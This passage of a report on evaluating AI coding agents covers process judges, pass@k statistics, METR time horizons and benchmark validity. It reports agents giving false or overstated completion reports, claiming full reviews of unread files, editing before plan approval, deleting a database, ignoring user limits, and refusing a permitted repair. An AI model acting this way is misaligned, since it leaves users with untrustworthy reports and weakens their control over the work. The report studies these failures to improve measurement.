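The figures on how agents read files are the hardest to interpret. Do and colleagues report rates of up to 98.5% and conclude that agents often act without reading the files they depend on. But their judge uses a fixed list of files, and it flags an agent for skipping a listed file or for unnecessarily reading an unlisted one. An agent that carefully opens an extra file can therefore be flagged just like one that opens nothing.

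To test the judges, Do and colleagues had three people label 200 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose, agreed with the majority on 96.5% of the labels for reading, 93.5% for resource use and 92.5% for changes to the environment, but only 72% for whether the agent had done the task. The last row of the table is therefore the least reliable. High agreement can also mislead when violations are rare. If 5% of attempts break a rule, a judge that never reports a violation will agree with people 95% of the time.

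The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the scaffold. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands changed the environment unnecessarily in 53% of the running and testing tasks, compared with 11% for smolagents and 5% for Agno. Written rules telling the agents to be careful hardly helped, moving the average rate of misbehaviour from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. When Do and colleagues also gave the agents narrower tools chosen for each task, such as one that can edit only a single function, the average fell to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands improved less, partly because its agents could still use the general file editor.

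### Reviewing the whole attempt

A second project called *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to review everything an agent did, from its first message to its final report. It comes from Explyt, which makes its own coding agent. The project uses 16 Java scenarios based on interviews with programmers and records of real use. A language model plays the user in each scenario twice, once as a neutral person and once as a rude one, so each agent produces 32 trajectories.

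GPT-5.4 scores each trajectory on the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, use of tools and how pleasant the agent was to work with. It must cite evidence for each score. Where possible, automatic checks also run tests or verify that the agent changed only the permitted files. The overall quality index is the plain average of the five judged scores and the share of scenarios that passed the automatic checks.

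| Scaffold and model | Quality index | Automatic checks passed | Compliance with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explyt, Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 81.2% | 75 |
| Explyt, GPT-5.5 | 73.0 | 75.0% | 70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1 | 90.6% | 62 |
| Explyt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.8 | 87.5% | 50 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed the most automatic checks of any agent on the full leaderboard but came fifth overall. DeepSeek V4 Flash also did well on the checks, but according to the reviews, it often did so by ignoring the steps, formats and limits the user had set.

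The written reviews can also explain a score that would otherwise mislead. Kimi K2.6 came last, with a quality index of 28.1. According to its reviews, most of its trouble came from badly formatted tool calls, which Podivilov and colleagues traced to a fault at the service that hosted the model. The agent could use its tools once the format was right, but it would have looked like a poor programmer if judged by its pass rate alone.

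The scores are fairly stable, with five runs of the same agent giving a quality index of about 67 and a standard deviation of 0.9. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and Podivilov and colleagues have not yet formally studied whether people agree with theirs. To test whether judges favour their own family of models, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare the same pairs of trajectories, one from each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, made up of 18% where each picked its own family's agent and 5% where each picked the other's. This matters most for close results, and Explyt's own scaffold ranks first on the leaderboard.

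### Is the report true?

After a long task, a user may read only the agent's closing message. Gao, who tested the two patches for Django's `flush`, distinguishes four things that such a message can conflate: which check the user asked for, whether it ran, what the result was, and what the agent claimed based on that result.

In one of Gao's cases, an agent edited a Django function and used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function when it starts, so the runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites. The agent reported a fix anyway. Gao later started the runner with the original function and then switched to the agent's version. The tests ran, and both target checks failed.

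A correct verdict can also come with a false account of the evidence. In another experiment, Gao asked two models to report on 16 checks under varying conditions. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but the models misstated the facts in 16 of those answers and claimed more than the evidence supported in another 11. The sample is too small and too selective to estimate a general rate.

A repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. On a task from a C++ library, models wrote notes attributing the bug to the position that a function returned, and repairs based on those notes worked. But when Gao replayed the original code, the position was right in all 32 test cases, while the contents of the array were wrong in 12 of them. A developer who trusted the notes would have misunderstood the bug.

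False reports are common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real sessions, against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Most reports make several claims, so the share of claims that are false or unsupported must be lower.

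Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The code and tests were fine, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Sorting out a problem like this took a median of three further messages from the user.

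Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents asked to review a set of files read them all, and whether they disclosed any they hadn't read. Three of the five scenarios were code reviews and two were reviews of other documents. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Across twelve models, 68% of attempts left at least one file unread, and in 80% of those the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

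The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 77%, but their readers at least knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

*AgentSWE* (2026) suggests that users should believe an agent's admission of failure more readily than its claim of success. The paper's records contradicted nine agent reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

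An agent's report is easier to check than most of what this kind of review covers, because the log records what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in the report with the log. It found 87% of the claims that people had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

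### The case for judging only the product

Many people would say that only the result matters, because most tasks have more than one good solution and many ways of reaching each. In *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, 44 of the 204 passing patches shared no lines with the developers' fix. Anyone who grades the process needs some idea of what a good process looks like, and may mark down an agent for working differently. Sahoo and colleagues' 15 valid but unusual passes illustrate this problem, as does the fixed reading list in *SWE-Misbehavior*. Few employers would mind, either, if a developer remembered a known fix instead of working it out again.

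The argument for evaluating the process is that the final code shows too little of what the agent did. SWE-bench's grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, so the tests can't detect anything else the agent did to the user's computer. Do and colleagues cite a founder's account of an agent that deleted a startup's database. An agent could do that during a task and still submit a correct patch.

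Much of this disagreement goes away if the product being graded includes everything the agent leaves behind. A grader can compare the whole machine before and after the attempt, not just the patch, and check the agent's closing report against the log. To detect remembered fixes and lucky passes, graders need more results rather than a closer look at each attempt. A remembered fix doesn't help on a new task, and an agent that passes by luck will fail some of the time when it repeats the task.

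A few failures would still not show up in anything the agent leaves behind. The reviewers in Explyt's study found agents that began editing before the user had approved the plan. If the user would have approved it anyway, the final code, the machine and perhaps even the report would be the same. Someone who asks to approve a plan first presumably wants the chance to reject it, and only the record of the attempt shows whether the agent waited.

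## What does each way of scoring take capability to be?

Suppose a grader never makes a mistake, and an agent succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a benchmark's tasks. With four attempts at each task, the agent might score 99% if only one has to succeed, but 24% if all four do.

A claim about what an agent can do requires correct verdicts, but it also depends on the set of tasks, the number of attempts, the limit on time and computing, the scaffold, and the rule for combining the verdicts into one number. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

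### One success or four?

Let p be the chance that an agent solves a particular task in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. Averaging these probabilities over a benchmark's tasks gives pass@k and pass^k, respectively, and the ordinary resolution rate is pass@1.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely on the other two scores. All three agents in this table average 70%.

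| Chance of solving each task | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 40% on the other half | 70% | 94% | 51% |
| 100% on 70% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Real agents are more consistent than the top row suggests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in METR's data on 26 models, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the chance of success had depended only on the model and how long the task takes a person.

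Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate the scores from repeated attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a task, with n at least k, and c of them succeed, the estimates are

at least one of k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

all of k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The formulas go through every group of k attempts and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. If 7 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 4, there are 210 groups of four, and 35 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for all four is 17%. Simply calculating 0.7⁴ gives 24%. That shortcut is too high on average, because an agent that gets lucky in the ten attempts raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

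The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If someone can reliably recognise a correct result, one success in four attempts is enough. This is roughly true of proofs, since the proof checker rejects the failures. But a shopkeeper with four patches that round prices in different ways still has to find out which one is right. If an agent changes a company's systems every night without supervision, the company needs something closer to success on every attempt.

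Extra attempts also give a weak grader more chances to accept a wrong patch. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but each of its wrong patches has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests. With four attempts, at least one passes 34% of the time.

### One mistake in twenty

Most of the benchmarks in this report give no credit for a task unless every required test passes. If a task has twenty independent requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all twenty only 36% of the time. At 98% it finishes 67% of such tasks, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A small increase in the share of requirements met can therefore look like a large increase in ability.

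Requirements usually aren't independent, though. If the agent completely misunderstands one task in twenty and does the rest perfectly, it meets 95% of the requirements and finishes 95% of the tasks. If it instead fails each of the twenty requirements on a different twentieth of the tasks, it still meets 95% of the requirements but finishes none of the tasks. The share of requirements met and the share of tasks finished therefore have to be measured separately, as SWE-CoWork does by reporting both the share of new tests passed and the assignments completed.

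All-or-nothing scoring makes most sense when a partial success could do harm. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 broken live applications to repair. One set of checks tests whether the application handles new traffic properly after the repair. Another tests whether the repair survives a restart, protected data is intact and the agent stayed within its permissions. An agent could make an application look healthy again by deleting all the messages waiting in a backlogged queue, but that should not earn half credit, because the messages would be lost. The best set-up passed both sets of checks in 64.3% of its attempts.

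A program that fails one requirement of a large assignment might need an hour of repairs or might be useless, and a score of zero doesn't show which.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes longer tasks harder, even if no single requirement is harder. An agent that meets each independent requirement 95% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task with about 13 or 14 requirements. If it halves its error rate to 2.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a task with about 27. This suggests that we could also describe an agent by the length of the tasks it can finish.

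### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. Calculating this 50% horizon takes five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and security that a program can score automatically. The version called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours.
2. People attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's figure.
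3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t.
5. It finds the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α sets how capable the agent is and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). Suppose the horizon is two hours and β is 0.6. The agent then has a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is only 24 minutes.

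The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already works on the code might therefore need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

By May 2026 the suite's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

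The update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure therefore covers tasks with a checkable answer, not everything a programmer does.

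### How much does the horizon depend on METR's choices?

Some of the uncertainty comes from the curve. METR (2026) analyzed its own assumptions and found that results on very easy tasks strongly affect the curve's slope. For recent models at the time, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered more, often making the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

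Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time curve instead of assuming a straight line. The curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so a horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 represents much less progress than one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects older models. But the relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data, so a future doubling may also mean more or less than a past one.

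The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats them as exact and ignores failed human attempts. A task that half the people failed is presumably harder than the successful times suggest, and accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, for instance if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

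A small group of similar tasks can also have too much influence. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original 2025 suite tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from security contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at ordinary programming.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that horizons on real work are far shorter. At 80% success, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from a general index of capability, which may account for some of the difference. The rest is less surprising because METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In its study with project maintainers,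 METR (2026) also got a horizon one-sixth as long for the same model when it asked whether people would merge the model's patches.

### Payment as a measure

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses dollars to make a score easier to interpret, much as a time horizon uses hours. It has 1,488 real freelance jobs for which clients paid $1 million in total. In some, the model writes a patch, which the benchmark grades by operating the finished application as a user would. In others, the model chooses the best of several proposals, and the benchmark compares its choice with the original manager's.

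If job i paid vᵢ dollars, and sᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the agent's earnings are the sum of vᵢsᵢ. Dividing the earnings by the total value of the jobs gives the percentage of the available money earned. Consider nine jobs worth $250 each and one worth $7,750. An agent that completes only the nine small ones solves 90% of the jobs but earns 22.5% of the money. An agent that completes only the large one solves 10% and earns 77.5%.

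The payment score comes closer to measuring what an employer cares about if prices reflect how valuable or difficult the work is. But prices also reflect how urgently the client wanted the job done and how many freelancers were available. An expensive job may be tedious for a person and easy for a model. The earnings are also hypothetical, because no client has accepted the model's work.

Weighting by payment also makes the score noisier. In the example, one job carries more than three quarters of the weight. If the outcomes of all ten jobs are equally uncertain, the payment-weighted score varies by chance as much as a plain average over fewer than two jobs.

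### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Education researchers developed item-response models to compare students who had answered different exam questions. The model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, based on who answered what correctly, without using hours or dollars.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page applies the simplest version, a Rasch model, to results on the 113 tasks in DeepSWE:

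p = σ(θ − z + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the agent's ability, z is the task's difficulty and c adjusts for the testing condition. Ignoring c, an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the task is one unit easier, and a 27% chance if it is one unit harder. An agent tested only on hard tasks can therefore be compared with one tested only on easy tasks, if other agents have attempted both kinds.

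The lab had 36,289 results from 68 agent set-ups. It fitted the model to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. If you pick one success and one failure at random from the test data, the model gives the success a higher probability about 84.5% of the time. The figure for the data used in fitting was almost the same, so the model hadn't just memorised those results. But the test doesn't show how well the model would predict results on new tasks, because the same tasks appear in both parts of the data.

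A Rasch model also assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard. If one agent is better at Rust and another at TypeScript, a single ability number for each can't capture that difference. The model also can't distinguish a hard task from an unfair one. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, nearly every agent fails and the model estimates a high difficulty. A task that weak agents pass more often than strong ones may be unfair.

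Nguyen and Fithian found that when they used this method to estimate abilities from METR's data and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved curve did. So METR's chart may be a good picture of general ability on its tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

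Item-response models also underlie a much-discussed estimate of how fast AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that this finding concerns well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When other companies' models were included, the ratio was 1.4.

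Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to more complex work. An agent could start improving twice as fast at meeting stated requirements without improving any faster at noticing that the accountant's rounding rule is missing. "Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Stretching the scale evenly wouldn't change the ratio, but if a point is easier to gain at the top than at the bottom, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale.

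### Scaffold, computing and luck

In 2025, Brand and Denain collected scores for three models on SWE-bench Verified in different scaffolds.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) |

Some of the models in Epoch AI's runs often failed because they couldn't use the tools they had been given. That limitation matters to someone who plans to use those tools, but it is weak evidence of how well the model programs. Newer models' results still differ widely between tools. GPT-5.5's rate of producing working code, for example, was 22 points higher in Cursor than in Codex.

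The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The SWE-bench website ranks simple agents alongside systems that make several attempts and review them before submitting one. It also has a separate ranking in which every model gets only a command line. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI reports results in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. Using the same scaffold compares models more fairly, but it may disadvantage a model trained to use other tools. Fu and colleagues ran nearly every model in its own company's scaffold, which is closer to comparing the products people buy.

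Scores also depend on the computing resources an agent is given. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models' scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) isolated the effect of memory and processing power, and found that success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous limits. Under tight limits, installing a large library can crash the container even if the agent's plan was sound.

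Researchers also have to decide whether to count such crashes as failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the model provider's servers fail in another 10. The score is 60% if those 10 count as failures and 67% if they are excluded. Epoch AI's DeepSWE results exclude provider errors but count timeouts as failures. In Incident-Arena, a model sometimes refused a repair because it mistook the task for hacking, and the refusal counted as a failure after three retries.

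Even with all of this fixed, the score varies by chance. If N tasks are a random sample from some larger population of tasks, and the agent attempts each one k times, the squared standard error of the average score is

B/N + W/(Nk),

where B is the variance of p between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between attempts at the same task. The table below applies this to two of the agents that average 70%, with N = 100.

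| Chance of solving each task | Standard error, one attempt per task | Standard error, four attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% on half, 40% on the other half | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |

More attempts reduce only the second term. For the agent in the bottom row, even a million attempts per task would leave a standard error of 3 points, because a different hundred tasks might include more or fewer hard ones. Real agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so researchers will often learn more from adding tasks than from repeating attempts. Comparing two agents on the same tasks also helps, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores.

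### Does the score measure software engineering?

Even with a suitable scaffold and small error bars, the score may not measure what people think it does. Researchers call this a question of construct validity. The construct is what they want to measure, such as skill at software engineering, and a measure is valid to the extent that it reflects the construct.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest asking, among other things, whether the tasks are representative of real ones and whether a single number describes the agents well enough. SWE-bench Verified falls short on the first question. Brand and Denain, in an analysis for Epoch AI, found that developers had rated 39% of its tasks as taking less than 15 minutes and another 52% as taking 15 minutes to an hour. Only three of the 500 were rated above four hours. These ratings are for an engineer who knows the code, and they may be too low. When METR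 had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Brand and Denain cite a classification in which 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Almost half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. The screening for unfair tasks also removed many vague requests.

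The mix of tasks can change the score a lot. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the tasks that take less than an hour and 40% of the longer ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where about 9% of the tasks are longer, it would score 85.5%. At a company where half the tasks are longer, it would score 65%, even if the tasks were described as clearly and graded as fairly as those in the benchmark.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. OpenAI later found how many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and how much the models had memorised. Both findings weaken the claim, but its scope still seems right. Raykar (2025) makes the same point from a user's perspective in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, noting that Claude's 80% on SWE-bench didn't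 mean it could complete 80% of Raykar's requests in one go.

A narrow benchmark can still be useful if people don't treat its results as evidence of broader capability. The table lists what each main type of benchmark takes as given and the claim a high score would support, assuming the grader is accurate and the agent hasn't seen the answers.

| Type and example | Source of the specification | Oracle | Unit of work | Help allowed | Scoring rule | Claim a high score supports |
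|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged fix (SWE-bench Verified) | A user's issue report | Tests from the merged fix | One small patch | Codebase and tools, no questions | Share of tasks with every test passed | Fixes clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects |
| Clarified fix (SWE-bench Pro) | Rewritten issue and list of requirements | Tests from the merged fix | One medium-sized patch | Names that the tests call | Share of tasks with every test passed | Carries out detailed instructions in an existing project |
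| Invented feature (DeepSWE) | The task writer's description | Handwritten tests of behaviour | One large patch | Codebase and tools, no internet | Share of attempts passed | Builds a well-described feature |
| State of a machine (Terminal-Bench) | Written instructions | Script that inspects the machine | One command-line job | Tools in a container | Share of tasks with every check passed | Gets a machine into a described state |
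| Live repair (Incident-Arena) | Measurements of the healthy system | Checks under traffic and after a restart | One fault, within 60 minutes | Logs, metrics and limited permissions | Share of attempts that pass both sets of checks | Restores a broken service without doing damage |
| Scattered requirements (SWE-CoWork) | Colleagues and workplace records | Hidden tests | One large assignment | Questions to simulated colleagues | Assignments completed, and share of new tests passed | Finds out what a company wants and builds it |
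| Maintainer review (METR's study) | The project's written and unwritten standards | Maintainers' decisions | One small patch | One attempt, no feedback | Share accepted, adjusted for strict reviewers | Writes patches that maintainers would merge unchanged |
| Written criteria (sudo L7) | Engineers' hidden criteria | Language model that can run the program | One vague request | Codebase and tools | Share of attempts that meet every decisive criterion | Works as senior engineers expect |
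| Security (SusVibes) | Feature description and unstated security needs | Functional tests and security tests | One feature | Codebase and tools | Share that both work and are secure | Writes features that resist known attacks |
| Speed (GSO) | The old program's behaviour | Tests of output and running time | One optimisation | Script that runs the slow part | Share with correct outputs and 95% of the expert's speed | Speeds up a program about as much as an expert did |
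| Repeated changes (SlopCodeBench) | A series of requests | Tests after each request | One program, extended several times | The agent's own earlier code | Share of requests with every test passed | Keeps extending its own program without breaking it |
| Proof (Vero) | Formal specifications | Proof checker | One small project | 90 minutes with the checker | Projects with every specification proved | Writes code that provably meets a given specification |
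| Paid work (SWE-Lancer) | A client's job description | Tests of the whole application, or a manager's choice | One freelance job | Codebase and tools | Total payment for the jobs passed | Completes freelance jobs worth a given amount |
| Time horizon (METR's task suite) | Written instructions | Automatic scoring | One task with a known human time | Tools, within time and token limits | Human time at which predicted success is 50% | Completes self-contained tasks of a given length half the time |
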